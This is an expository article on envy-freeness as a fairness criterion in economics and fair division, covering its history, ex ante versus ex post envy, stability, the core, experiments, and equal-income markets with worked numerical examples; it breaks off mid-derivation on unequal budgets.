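# Envy-Freeness as a Test of Fair Allocation, and Why It Is Hard to Meet After the Fact in Large Groups

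## The envy test and where it came from

Envy-freeness is a criterion of fairness for dividing things among people with equal claims to them. An allocation meets the criterion when nobody, judging by their own tastes, would prefer what someone else received. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have applied it to cakes, inheritances, the rooms and rent of a shared flat, and the tasks and salaries of a workforce. When the goods can be finely divided, equal shares always meet it. When a large group shares scarce or indivisible goods, a careful procedure can give everyone prospects that nobody would trade for another's, but many people would still want to trade once they know who got what.

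### The exchange economy

Economists usually state the test for an exchange economy, a model in which a group divides a fixed total and produces nothing. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007), a survey of the field, opens with a version in which n agents share a stock Ω of several infinitely divisible goods. A *bundle* x_i is agent i's share, including any payment made or received. An *allocation* is a list of bundles (x_1, …, x_n) that adds up to Ω. A utility function u_i represents agent i's ranking of bundles, so u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) means that agent i likes x at least as much as y. The size of the difference in utility has no meaning, and agents care only about their own bundles.

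An allocation is *efficient*, or Pareto-efficient after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is *envy-free* if

u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(x_j) for all agents i and j.

Neither envy-freeness nor efficiency guarantees the other. For example, two agents share six apples and six pears. Agent 1 values an apple as much as two pears, so u_1 = 2a + p, where a and p are the numbers of apples and pears. Agent 2 has the opposite taste, so u_2 = a + 2p. If each gets three apples and three pears, both have a utility of 9. Neither envies the other because the bundles are identical, but the division is inefficient because both would reach 12 if agent 1 took all the apples and agent 2 all the pears. That second allocation is efficient and also envy-free, since each agent would get only 6 from the other's bundle. Giving agent 1 all the fruit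 is efficient too, but agent 2 then envies agent 1.

Envy-freeness does not equalise utilities either. If agent 1 has the six apples and one pear, and agent 2 has the other five pears, their utilities are 13 and 10. Agent 2 still does not envy agent 1, because agent 1's bundle would give agent 2 only 8. Agent 1 can hold up to one and a half pears along with the apples before agent 2 becomes envious, since at that point agent 2 values both bundles at 9.

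Thomson reports that Varian and, separately, Feldman and Kirman proved in 1974 that at least one agent envies no one in any efficient allocation. If every agent envied someone, we could go from any agent to someone that agent envies, then to someone the second agent envies, and so on. With finitely many agents, this path must eventually return to an agent already visited, forming a loop. The agents on that loop could each take the next one's bundle and all be better off, which contradicts efficiency.

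Efficient, envy-free allocations exist in exchange economies under standard assumptions, but they may not exist when people produce the goods and differ in productivity.

### From Ehrenfest to Varian

The idea is older than its usual citation. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who later won a Nobel prize, once asked the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, his doctoral supervisor, what fairness is. Ehrenfest answered, roughly, that a division is fair if neither of us wants what the other has. Thomson notes that Tinbergen later wrote that the test grew out of conversations with Ehrenfest. Tinbergen also told the story to the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm at a Paris conference in 1962. Kolm's *Justice and Equity* (1997) dates Ehrenfest's suggestion to 1925, while Heilmann and Wintein's *No envy* puts it in the late 1920s.

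For a long time, the earliest known text on the envy test was Tinbergen's *Redelijke Inkomensverdeling* (1946), a Dutch book on reasonable incomes that applies the test to wages and occupations. Heilmann and Wintein then reported in *No Envy* (2021) that Tinbergen had already set out the test, with graphs and equations, in a Dutch social science journal in 1930. An English version of the 1930 article appeared as *Mathematical Psychology*, by Tinbergen, Heilmann and colleagues (2021). According to Heilmann and Wintein, welfare economists produced nothing as detailed until the early 1970s.

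For wages, a bundle includes a job as well as a salary, so someone with an easy job and low pay may not want to trade places with someone who works harder and earns more. Tinbergen did not think such considerations alone could settle incomes. In a *Letter to G.A.M. Vogelaar*, Tinbergen (1953) explained that "reasonable" in the book's title meant a compromise between justice and productivity. The argument about justice began with identical people, and the complications arose because people differ.

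Mathematicians reached the test by a different route. Hugo Steinhaus began the study of fair division in 1948 with a weaker condition, proportionality, which requires that each of n people get a share they value at 1/n of the whole or more. In 1958 George Gamow and Marvin Stern posed a puzzle about sharing brandy among three people who disagree over which glass holds the most. *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share* (2024) credits them with the first formal statement of envy-freeness, though Tinbergen's 1930 article now puts that in doubt. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) says more cautiously that Gamow and Stern suggested the idea and that Foley and Varian later argued it more formally.

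Union College (1999) uses a cake to show that a proportional division can still cause envy. Tom cuts a slice that he thinks is at least a third of the cake, but the others split the rest so that Dick's piece looks bigger to Tom than his own. An envy-free division is always proportional, however, if the pieces make up the whole cake and values add up across pieces. If none of the n pieces looks better to you than your own, yours must be worth at least 1/n of the cake to you. John Selfridge found the first envy-free cutting method for three people in 1960, and John Conway discovered it independently.

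The criterion became known in economics through Duncan Foley's 1967 dissertation on the public sector. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes the passage, which begins "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody would accept the change, the allocation is equitable. Kolm, who had a competing stake in this history, calls the passage a cursory remark. Kolm's own book, published in French in 1971, worked out the criterion's properties at length under the name "equity". In the same year, David Schmeidler and Menahem Yaari circulated a paper that used "fair" for allocations that are both envy-free and efficient, and Varian's 1974 article adopted that usage. According to Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, Varian regarded the two conditions as only a minimal requirement, because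 they consider only people's preferences and the total to be shared.

Philosophers began using the envy test soon afterwards. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin defended an ideal of equality of resources that relies heavily on envy-free allocation, as a journal's editors noted when they introduced Varian's essay assessing his attempt.

### Why economists took it up

Thomson explains the appeal of envy-freeness by comparing it with what economists had before 1967. The social welfare functions of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson rank whole distributions of utility, and they often rely on comparing one person's utility with another's. Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice doesn't use utilities, but it is so abstract that it leaves out the goods and bundles, and with them most of what distinguishes one sharing problem from another. According to Thomson, envy-freeness was the first criterion of equity for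 concrete allocation problems that used only people's preference rankings.

Both sides of the inequality use agent i's own utility function, so doubling agent 1's utility numbers does not change the result of any comparison. Checking an allocation takes n(n − 1) comparisons, each between one person's own bundle and someone else's. Thomson points out that an economist who knows only the rates at which people would trade small amounts, the information price theory usually relies on, cannot tell whether an allocation is envy-free, because another person's bundle may be very different from one's own.

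The condition is also symmetric, since everyone compares their bundle with everyone else's. Kolm gives an equivalent formulation, in which every agent likes the allocation at least as much as any reshuffling of the same bundles among the same people. Two people with identical tastes must therefore rank their two bundles equally, even if the bundles contain different things.

Kolm also defended envy-freeness by appeal to freedom. If everyone chooses from the same menu, nobody envies anybody, because a person who preferred another's bundle could have chosen it. Conversely, if all the bundles in an envy-free allocation were put on one menu, each person would be content to choose the bundle they already have. So an allocation is envy-free exactly when equal freedom of choice could have produced it. The menu may be hypothetical, since a dictator could impose an envy-free allocation without offering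 anyone a choice.

Robert Sugden complained in 1984 that Varian's theory gives very little explanation of why its properties are desirable. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, who report this complaint, are concerned instead about applying the test to people who start with unequal property. For example, two agents have the same utility function, u = xy, but agent 1 owns two units of good x and one of good y, while agent 2 owns one of each. Trade at market prices leaves agent 1 with (7/4, 7/6) and agent 2 with (5/4, 5/6), and agent 2 envies agent 1. Pooling everything and splitting it equally would remove the envy, but it would leave agent 1 with a utility of 1.5, down from 2 before trade. They propose counting envy only between people who began with the same resources. The original test best suits the problem Varian considered, dividing a fixed total of goods, when everyone has the same claim on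 that total.

### What the word "envy" means here

In ordinary speech, envy is a painful feeling about another person's good fortune. On that basis, Archibald and Donaldson argued in 1979 that economists may speak of envy only if people's welfare depends on what others consume, which it does not in the exchange economy. Thomson answers that the term refers to an operation, in which agent i "envies" agent j if i ranks x_j above x_i, whatever i may feel. Kolm observes that an allocation can fail the test even among people who feel no envy because they are not prone to it. Several writers have tried to replace the word. Louis Gevers proposed "permutation-proof", and Velez prefers "noncontestable". Thomson kept "envy" because it is the usual term.

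The wording does matter when people care about each other's consumption. Foley asked about changing places, so that you get my bundle when I get yours. The inequality above compares the two bundles but leaves out what you would get. When people do care about what others have, Velez argues that Foley's question is the better one.

### Before the draw and after it

Suppose two people want the same prize. Whoever doesn't get it envies the other. Destroying the prize would end the envy but waste the prize. Money might compensate the loser, but Velez notes that if both people care only about the prize, no division of any sum will remove the envy.

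They can toss a coin. Let the prize be worth v_i to person i and nothing be worth 0. Before the toss each person holds a lottery worth v_i/2 to them, and the other's lottery is worth v_i/2 to them as well. The toss is therefore *ex ante envy-free*: nobody prefers another's lottery over bundles, judged before the draw. Afterwards the loser has 0 and would get v_i from the winner's bundle, so the result is not *ex post envy-free*, which requires no envy in the allocation that actually comes about. An allocation rule that is free of envy in every possible outcome is also free of it on average, and so ex ante. The coin shows that the converse fails. (Utility numbers now carry more weight than before, since they describe how a person ranks gambles. They still allow no comparison between persons.)

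The person in charge of the prize often does not know how much anyone wants it. An agent's private information, here the value v_i, is the agent's *type*. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and any payments. "The prize goes to whoever reports the higher value" is a mechanism, but it works poorly if agents can exaggerate without penalty. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's type truthfully is a best choice when the others do so too, and *strategy-proof* if it is a best choice whatever the others report. The coin toss is strategy-proof because it ignores all reports. A mechanism is *individually rational* if nobody is worse off than by staying out. Pooling and equal division violated this condition for the richer trader above.

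The *interim* stage lies between the two dates, and economists use the term in two ways. In one, agents know their own type but not the others' types or the result. The coin toss passes the envy test in this sense, since a person who values the prize at v expects v/2 from either position. In the other, agents know their own bundle but not what the others got. With one prize and two people, each person can work out the other's bundle from their own, but with three people they might not be able to. Suppose a woman holds a second prize worth 6 to her. She knows that one of the other two people holds a first prize worth 10 to her and the other holds nothing, but she thinks each is equally likely to be the winner. Each of their bundles is worth 5 to her on average, so she envies neither, but she will envy the winner once she learns who it is.

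### What "large" can mean

Theorems about large groups differ in what grows with the number of agents, n. In the first kind of large economy, the total stock of goods, Ω, grows in proportion to n, so goods per head stay fixed. The neatest case is the replica economy, which contains k copies of every agent and every unit of every good. In the second kind, Ω stays fixed as n grows, so Ω/n shrinks towards zero. The third kind is an idealisation, the *continuum economy*, in which agents correspond to the points of an interval and each has zero weight. Totals become integrals, and no single agent affects them.

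A fair lottery is envy-free ex ante but can leave many people envious ex post. If 100 people each want a prize and there are 50 prizes, everyone has an even chance, and afterwards 50 people envy someone. If there is only one prize, everyone has a one in a hundred chance, and afterwards 99 people envy the winner. Counting ordered pairs of people instead reverses the ranking, since 2,500 of the 9,900 pairs involve envy with 50 prizes and only 99 do with one. In a continuum of people with prizes for half of them, exactly half go without, so the total is certain even though each person's result is not.

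The continuum also removes each person's influence on everyone else. In a replica economy, one person's false report can still shift a price or someone's odds slightly, though typically by less as k grows. A mechanism that is incentive compatible in the continuum may therefore be only approximately so among a thousand real people.

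## Why an allocation without envy is called stable

Economists credit envy-freeness with a practical advantage as well as a moral one, because people have less reason to challenge a division that passes the test. Bartkowiak argues in *Envy-free is fair enough* (2026) that division methods built on envy-freeness and its weaker forms lead to more stable and acceptable outcomes.

In an ex post envy-free allocation, everyone knows who holds what and nobody prefers another person's bundle, so nobody proposes an exchange. Passing bundles around a circle of people fails for the same reason, since each person would end up with a bundle that somebody else holds now. If the bundles include jobs, nobody can complain that they would be better off in a colleague's role at that colleague's pay. Someone who wants to reopen the whole division cannot point to anyone whose share they would rather have. Echenique,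 Miralles and Zhang (2020), in *Fairness and Efficiency for Allocations with Participation Constraints*, imagine Alice taking her envy of Bob to court, where the most natural remedy to ask for is a swap, but nobody has such a case to bring if there is no envy.

This stability covers only exchanges of whole bundles. The two agents who split their apples and pears equally did not envy each other, but both could gain by trading some pears for apples. An envy-free allocation rules out such partial trades only if it is also efficient. Stability also depends on timing. Before a coin toss for a prize, nobody wants to exchange chances, but afterward the loser would gladly toss again.

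### A swap takes two

Envy doesn't always lead to a voluntary swap, because a swap needs two willing people. Suppose n people own one house each and all rank the houses in the same order. The owner of the best house envies nobody, the owner of the second-best envies one person, and so on, so there are n(n − 1)/2 cases of envy. Yet no two owners will swap, because one of them would lose. Envious people may still complain or quarrel, or misreport their type to get someone else's bundle if a mechanism relies on reports.

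Envy can also persist when another allocation would remove it. Kandori, Serrano and Volij (2004), in *Decentralized Trade, Random Utility and the Evolution of Social Welfare*, simulated 30 students with 30 parking permits, ten for each of areas a, b and c. Ten students rank the areas a, b, c, ten rank them b, c, a and ten rank them c, a, b. The students meet in pairs and swap permits only if both gain. Trading can stop with every student holding their second-best permit. A student who holds b then won't trade with one who holds c and wants b, because c is the first student's worst permit. Every student envies ten others, although three-way exchanges would give them all their favourites.

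*Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) notes that an allocation in a housing market is efficient exactly when no circle of owners, however long, could all gain by passing their houses around. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) similarly concludes that when people have unrestricted preferences over bundles of indivisible goods, reaching the best allocation may take deals that involve any number of people and goods at once.

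### Trade with occasional mistakes

Envy matters in one model of voluntary trade, if people sometimes make mistakes. Ben-Shoham, Serrano and Volij's *The Evolution of Exchange* (2004) models house owners who meet in random pairs and swap when both gain, but now and then someone accepts a worse house. An allocation is *stochastically stable* if it still takes up a share of the time in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare. Every efficient allocation is stochastically stable if all mistakes are equally likely, but if more serious mistakes are rarer, only the allocations with the lowest envy level are, and these are always efficient.

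An owner's envy level is the number of people whose houses that owner prefers to their own, and the envy level of an allocation is the sum over all owners. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem share houses x, y and z. From best to worst, Ana ranks them x, y, z, Ben ranks them x, z, y and Cem ranks them z, x, y. There are six allocations:

| Ana | Ben | Cem | Envy level | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | x | z | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | yes |
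| x | y | z | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | yes |
| x | z | y | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | yes |
| y | z | x | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | no |
| z | x | y | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | no |
| z | y | x | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | no |

None of the allocations is envy-free, because Ana and Ben have the same favourite. Voluntary swaps lead from each inefficient allocation to an efficient one, where trade stops unless somebody makes a mistake.

In the version where worse mistakes are rarer, the chance that someone swaps their kth-best house for their mth-best is of the order ε^(m−k), where ε is a small number. Write yxz for the allocation in which Ana has y, Ben has x and Cem has z. Moving from xyz to yxz requires Ana to trade her best house for her second-best, a one-rank mistake with a chance of about ε. Ben gains, so he agrees. Moving back requires Ben to trade his best house for his worst, which has a chance of about ε². If ε is 1/100, Ana and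 Ben will swap houses in about one in a hundred meetings at xyz, but only about one in ten thousand at yxz. Similarly, moving from xzy to xyz takes a one-rank mistake by Ben, but moving back takes a two-rank mistake by Cem. Over a long period, the three owners spend nearly all their time at yxz, the allocation with the least envy.

If all mistakes have the same probability ε, each of these moves is as likely as its reverse, and all three efficient allocations are stochastically stable. In larger economies, even an inefficient allocation can be stochastically stable under this assumption.

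### Low envy as high welfare

Kandori, Serrano and Volij (2005), in a revised version of their paper, explained why envy turns up in this result. In their model each person's utility from a bundle has a fixed part, u, and a random part that changes from meeting to meeting. With a standard distribution for the random part, called logit noise, a person who holds bundle z accepts bundle z′ with probability

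exp(βu(z′)) / [exp(βu(z′)) + exp(βu(z))].

The larger β is, the fewer mistakes people make. If a group is as likely to consider a swap as its reversal, the chance of the swap divided by the chance of its reversal is exp(βΔ), where Δ is the change in the sum of everyone's utilities. In the long run, the share of time the economy spends at an allocation is therefore proportional to exp(β Σ u_i(x_i)). For any positive β, the economy spends the most time at the allocation with the largest sum of utilities, and that allocation's share approaches 100% as β grows.

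The result about envy is the special case in which each person's utility is N for their best of N houses, N − 1 for the next and so on down to 1. A mistake of m − k ranks then has a chance of about e^(−β(m−k)), which is the earlier rule with ε = e^(−β). Each person's envy level is N minus their utility, so total envy is N² minus the sum of utilities, and the allocation with the least envy also has the largest sum. In the example, yxz has a sum of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 and an envy level of 9 − 8 = 1. The owners spend about 59% of their time in this allocation if β = 1 and about 95% if β = 3.

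High welfare therefore makes an allocation last, and it coincides with low envy only if utility falls by one unit per rank. Suppose Ana's utility from x is 10 instead of 3. The sum of utilities is now 14 at xyz and still 8 at yxz, so xyz lasts, although it contains more envy. The scale of each person's utility here affects how likely they are to make mistakes, so Ana, who values x highly, almost never gives it up by accident. If some people err less than others, the process maximises a weighted sum that gives them more weight.

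Mistakes also solve the parking problem. In the simulations with β = 3, the students reached the best allocation and stayed there for a long time. If three pairs met every day, they would reach it in less than three years.

These results depend on traders considering only the current swap and having no claim to what they once owned. In *Mistakes in Cooperation*, Serrano and Volij (2003) studied a process in which groups can return to their original property and trade again. If nobody is indifferent between bundles, the market allocation is the one that lasts, even if some people envy others. If Ana, Ben and Cem start with x, y and z respectively, Ana and Cem already have their favourites and no reason to trade them, so Ben keeps y and envies both.

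### When envy comes with a claim

Hervés-Beloso and colleagues trace the idea of *justified envy* in school choice to a 2003 article by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez. A student's envy is justified if she prefers a school to her own and that school admitted someone with lower priority there. The school's own rule favours her, so she and the school could together overturn the assignment. Matching theorists call an assignment stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. When schools rank applicants by priority, this means that there is no justified envy, no student wants an empty seat, and no student attends a school they would rather leave.

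A stable allocation in this sense can still leave a lot of ordinary envy. Suppose two schools, North and South, have one seat each. At North, the order of priority is Dana, Fay, Eli, and at South it is Eli, Dana, Fay. Dana prefers South, Eli and Fay prefer North, and all three would rather have either seat than none. In the only stable assignment, Dana goes to North, Eli goes to South, and Fay gets no seat. Dana and Eli envy each other and would both gain by swapping. But Eli would then have the North seat despite Fay's higher priority there, so Fay's envy of him would be justified. Echenique and colleagues note that fairness and efficiency generally conflict in the standard model of school choice.

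Stable assignments can also come about without a central office. *Analysis of Stochastic Matching Markets* reports a result by Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate for two-sided matching. If pairs who would both rather be together keep forming at random, the process reaches a stable matching with probability one from any starting point, even if no one makes mistakes.

Outside schools it is less clear who has priority over whom. Echenique and colleagues use the participation constraint, which is the minimum each person must get to be willing to take part. Alice's envy of Bob is justified if Bob could take her bundle without falling below his minimum. Otherwise the swap would violate his rights. They prove that some efficient allocation gives everyone at least their minimum and leaves no strongly justified envy, meaning envy of someone who would still be strictly above their minimum after the swap.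 The proof assumes that people have linear utilities, as they do when they share out probabilities of getting indivisible objects and care about expected utility. In that case the envy is ex ante, meaning that people compare their chances before the objects are assigned.

Hervés-Beloso and colleagues propose a simpler rule for exchange economies, which counts envy only between people with exactly the same endowment. Ahmad (2017) had earlier applied the same restriction to housing markets. Market trade always meets this condition, because people with equal endowments have equal budgets and could have bought each other's bundles. Under this rule, judging trades and judging final bundles also give the same result, because a person prefers the trade of someone with the same endowment exactly when they prefer that person's final bundle. Without the restriction, the results can differ, since nobody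 in a market would rather have made someone else's trade, but people with different endowments may still envy each other's final bundles.

However, the rule is sensitive to small differences in what people start with. In one of the paper's examples, three people with the utility function √x + √y start with (0, 8), (4, 0) and (4, 0) and end up with (5.5, 5.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). The third person's envy of the second counts against this allocation. If the second had started with (4.1, 0) and the third with (3.9, 0), the same final bundles would pass the test.

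### Envy and the core

Economists have another notion of stability, the *core*, which is the set of allocations that no coalition can block. A coalition can block an allocation if its members could all do better by leaving with what they originally owned and dividing it among themselves.

If you and I start from equal shares, a core allocation normally contains no envy. Our two bundles average out to an equal share, so if I preferred yours to mine, I would normally prefer the equal share to mine as well, and I would have kept it. This reasoning fails with three or more people, because the average of my bundle and yours need not be an equal share. As Hervés-Beloso and colleagues report, Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proved in 1974 that core allocations reached from equal division can contain envy.

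For example, three agents start with two apples and two pears each. Agent 1 has the utility function 2a + p, and agents 2 and 3 have a + 2p, so each starts with a utility of 6. Suppose they agree on the following:

- Agent 1 gets five apples, with a utility of 10.
- Agent 2 gets one apple and three pears, with a utility of 7.
- Agent 3 gets three pears, with a utility of 6.

Agent 3 envies agent 2, whose bundle it values at 7, but agent 3 and another agent cannot both gain by leaving together. If agents 1 and 3 left with their four apples and four pears, agent 3 would need three of the pears to reach 6 again, which would leave agent 1 with 9 instead of 10. Agents 2 and 3 could reach a total of only 12, less than the 13 they have. Agents 1 and 2 cannot both gain by leaving either, since agent 1 would have at most 8.5 once agent 2 had 7.

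An efficient, envy-free allocation can also fall outside the core. For example, agent 1 could get four apples, worth 8 to them, while agents 2 and 3 each get one apple and three pears, worth 7. No agent envies another, but agents 1 and 2 could both do better by leaving with their combined original four apples and four pears. If agent 1 took the apples and 0.4 pears, and agent 2 took the other 3.6 pears, their shares would be worth 8.4 and 7.2. Agent 3 would be left with their original bundle, worth 6.

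Hervés-Beloso and colleagues define the envy-free core as the set of core allocations in which no one envies another person with the same endowment. It excludes the division in which agent 3 envies agent 2, because those two started with the same fruit.

### Whether people act on envy

In the laboratory, people often accept envy in return for equal earnings. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007), 204 participants at the University of Bonn bargained anonymously by computer. In one experiment, 96 people bargained in pairs over four indivisible objects, and in the other, 108 people bargained in groups of three over three objects and a small sum of money. The objects were worth different amounts to different players, and in nearly all rounds players could see one another's values. They exchanged proposals and messages for up to 10 or 12 minutes,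 and a group that failed to agree earned nothing in that round.

Pairs chose efficient allocations 85% of the time, allocations with the smallest possible gap in earnings 70% of the time, and envy-free ones 51% of the time. Groups of three did so 92%, 70% and 31% of the time. The 31% figure includes cases in which players used the money only to reduce envy.

Six of the two-person rounds separate envy from inequality. In three of them, the most equal efficient division contained envy. In one such round, this division gave each player objects they valued at 46 and 47 respectively, but the first player valued the partner's objects at 60. The alternative was an envy-free division that gave the players 55 and 38. Across the three rounds, 62 of the 70 pairs that reached agreement chose the equal division with envy, and 4 chose the unequal one without it. In the other three rounds, the equal division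 was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it, while none chose the unequal division with envy.

Herreiner and Puppe report that this difference is significant (p = 0.042) and conclude that envy-freeness matters as a secondary criterion, when efficiency and equality do not settle the choice. But the difference is only four pairs, and Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12.

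The envious players could have held out for another division, but most did not. This counts against the idea that envy alone makes people reopen a settlement, though the setting was unlikely to provoke much envy. The objects were tokens that the experimenters converted into money, so nobody had to live with a bundle they liked less than someone else's. Players could also compare earnings directly, which is harder in ordinary life. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that envy-freeness may matter more when people do not know each other's preferences, because each person can check for it using only their own.

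## Equal incomes as a way to an efficient allocation without envy

Equal division is always envy-free but usually wasteful, as in the example with apples and pears. If people start with equal shares and trade at market prices, the result is efficient and still envy-free. Except where people toss a coin, the final bundles in this section are certain, so "envy-free" means ex post envy-free.

Suppose two agents share 12 units of good x and 12 units of good y. Their utility functions are u_1 = x^(2/3) y^(1/3) and u_2 = x^(1/3) y^(2/3), so agent 1 cares more about x and agent 2 cares more about y. If each gets six units of each good, both have a utility of 6. At that point agent 1 would give up about two units of y for one more of x, and agent 2 would give up about two units of x for one more of y, so both would gain if agent 1 traded some y for agent 2's x at a rate of one for one.

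Suppose each good has a price of 1 and each agent has a budget of 12, the value of an equal share. With these utility functions, agent 1 spends two-thirds of any budget on x and agent 2 spends one-third. Agent 1 therefore buys (8, 4) and agent 2 buys (4, 8), which together use up the 12 units of each good.

| | Utility from own bundle | Utility from the other's bundle | Utility from equal division |
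|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6.35 | 5.04 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6.35 | 5.04 | 6 |

This is an *equal-income market allocation*: everyone has the same budget and buys their favourite affordable bundle at prices that clear the market.

### Why it works

The proof that nobody envies anybody takes two lines:

1. Every bundle that someone buys costs no more than the common budget, so agent i could have bought x_j.
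2. Agent i bought x_i instead, so u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(x_j).

Each agent can also afford an equal share of the goods, so nobody ends up worse off than under equal division. Each can afford the average of any group's bundles too, so no agent would prefer that average to their own bundle.

The allocation is efficient too. Suppose another division of the same goods made someone better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who gains must have a bundle that costs more than the budget, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least the budget, since anyone who could have been as well off for less would have had money left to do better. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods.

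Prices at which demand matches supply exist if preferences are continuous, monotonic and convex. Continuity means that a very small change in a bundle cannot reverse a clear preference. Monotonicity means that more of every good is always better. Convexity means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Because of convexity, a person with two favourite affordable bundles will accept any mixture of them, so demand can take the values in between and match supply.

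A market also needs little information. Its messages are roughly the prices and the trades people want at those prices. According to Thomson, no other mechanism that reaches efficient, envy-free allocations uses so small a range of messages.

### Tastes that are not convex

Gita and Hugo share six litres of red paint and four of blue. Each wants to cover as much wall as possible in a single colour, so each person's utility is the larger of the two amounts they hold. Six litres of either colour would give a utility of 6, but three litres of each would give only 3, so their tastes are not convex.

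The only efficient allocations give one person all the red paint and the other all the blue, and whoever gets the blue envies the other. They could avoid envy if each used four litres, but two litres of red would go to waste. No prices make demand match supply either. If both colours cost the same, each person's budget buys five litres of one colour, so total demand is ten litres of red, ten of blue, or five of each, but never the six of red and four of blue available. At any other prices, both want the cheaper colour.

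This problem is smaller in larger groups if the paint per head stays the same. Ten people with 30 litres of red and 20 of blue can each have five litres of one colour, six of them red and four blue, with no envy and no waste. Twelve people with 36 and 24 litres cannot do this exactly, but seven can have 5.14 litres of red each and five can have 4.8 litres of blue each, which leaves only mild envy.

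Gita and Hugo could also toss a coin for the red paint, but that would remove envy only before the toss. Cole and Tao (2020), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, note that efficiency and envy-freeness can conflict ex post even with only two people and two items, whether or not the items are divisible. They prove that lotteries can satisfy both conditions before the draw.

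The paint example relies on people having no use for a second colour. Varian showed in 1974 that convexity is unnecessary if people always want more of any single good and there are no two efficient allocations between which everyone is indifferent. The second condition is about the set of efficient allocations, so we can't check it by looking at each person's tastes separately.

Without such a condition, efficiency can conflict with even a much weaker test, which requires only that nobody get more of every good than somebody else. Maniquet (1996) proved this for non-convex preferences in *A Strong Incompatibility Between Efficiency and Equity in Non-Convex Economics*. Thomson notes that an example with two goods and three people is enough to prove it, even if everyone always wants more of each good.

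### People who work

A worker's bundle includes leisure as well as goods. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that an economy with production may have no efficient, envy-free allocation if people differ in skill. Thomson reports that this can happen even when utility and output are linear.

For example, Ines can bake ten loaves in a day and Jon can bake two. Ines values a day off as much as six loaves, and Jon values one as much as four. In any efficient plan Ines works all day, because each hour of her work yields more bread than she needs to make up for the lost rest. Jon's work yields less bread than his rest is worth to him, so he should take the day off and accept a little less bread. The exception is a plan that gives Jon no bread to give up for rest, but then he envies Ines, who has at least ten loaves.

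The remaining efficient plans differ only in how they split Ines's ten loaves. Ines envies Jon unless she gets at least six more loaves than he does, and Jon envies Ines unless she gets at most four more, so every split leaves at least one of them envious.

| Loaves for Ines, Jon | Ines: own bundle, Jon's bundle | Jon: own bundle, Ines's bundle | Who is envious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10, 6 | 4, 10 | Jon |
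| 8, 2 | 8, 8 | 6, 8 | Jon |
| 7.5, 2.5 | 7.5, 8.5 | 6.5, 7.5 | both |
| 7, 3 | 7, 9 | 7, 7 | Ines |
| 6, 4 | 6, 10 | 8, 6 | Ines |

In the third row, Ines and Jon would each rather have the other's bundle. This can't happen at an efficient allocation of a fixed stock, because swapping bundles would make both better off. Here they can't just trade places, because Jon would bake only two loaves in Ines's job.

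Unequal skills do not always cause this problem. If Ines valued a day off at four loaves and Jon at six, the split of 7.5 and 2.5 would leave no envy. More generally, Thomas Piketty found in 1994 that if output is linear in labour, efficient, envy-free allocations exist as long as less productive people always need more compensation than more productive people for giving up leisure. They also exist if everyone has the same skills or the same tastes. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues report a conjecture by Pazner and Schmeidler that whenever two people's labour has different prices in every technologically efficient plan, some preferences will make envy unavoidable.

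The trouble comes from labour, not from production itself. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, studied economies whose inputs, such as raw materials, are useful only for making other goods. If everyone owns an equal share of the inputs and the profits, everyone has the same budget and the two-line proof applies.

Kranich nevertheless thinks that envy-freeness is the wrong test in such economies. Suppose one person likes only good 1 and another likes only good 2. A plan that uses all the inputs to make good 1 and gives it all to the first person is efficient, and the second person does not envy the first because good 1 is useless to them. But the second person could reasonably object to how the group used its common resources.

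Economists have tried two ways of extending equal incomes to workers. Varian divides the goods equally and lets all workers keep their own time and what they earn from it. Ines then gets ten loaves and Jon none, as in the first row of the table. Varian counts Jon's envy only if he would still want Ines's loaves after working the five days he would need to bake them himself. Biswas (1987), in *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market*, objects that this may demand too much of less able people, and asks whether a woman deserves her poverty if she refuses to work the 22 hours a day she would need to match a colleague's output.

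The second way is to count everyone's time as part of the common stock and then equalise budgets. Ines's day is worth ten loaves and Jon's is worth two, so each gets a budget of six. A day off would cost Ines ten loaves, so she works all day and spends her budget on bread. Jon buys his day off for two loaves and has four left, as in the last row of the table. Now Ines envies Jon, because her skill makes her leisure expensive. She ends up with a utility of 6, while Jon has 8.

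### People who start with unequal property

Ordinary markets do not start from equal budgets. In the earlier example, two traders with the same tastes started with (2, 1) and (1, 1), and envy remained after they traded. The market clears when a unit of y costs 1.5 times as much as a unit of x, so if x costs 1, their budgets are 3.5 and 2.5. The poorer trader ends up with a utility of about 1.04 and would get about 2.04 from the richer one's bundle, but cannot afford it, so the first line of the proof fails.

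Hervés-Beloso and colleagues show that this holds generally. If one person starts with at least as much of every good as another and more of some, the richer person never envies the poorer one after market trade. If the two also have the same tastes and always want more of each good, the poorer person always envies the richer one.

People with different tastes can tolerate some inequality. Take the economy with 12 units of each good again, but let the budgets m_1 and m_2 differ. For each unit of money, agent 1 buys twice as much x as agent 2 and half as much y, so

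u_1(x_1) / u_1(x_2) = 2^(1/3) × m_1/m_2 ≈ 1.26 × m_1/m_2.

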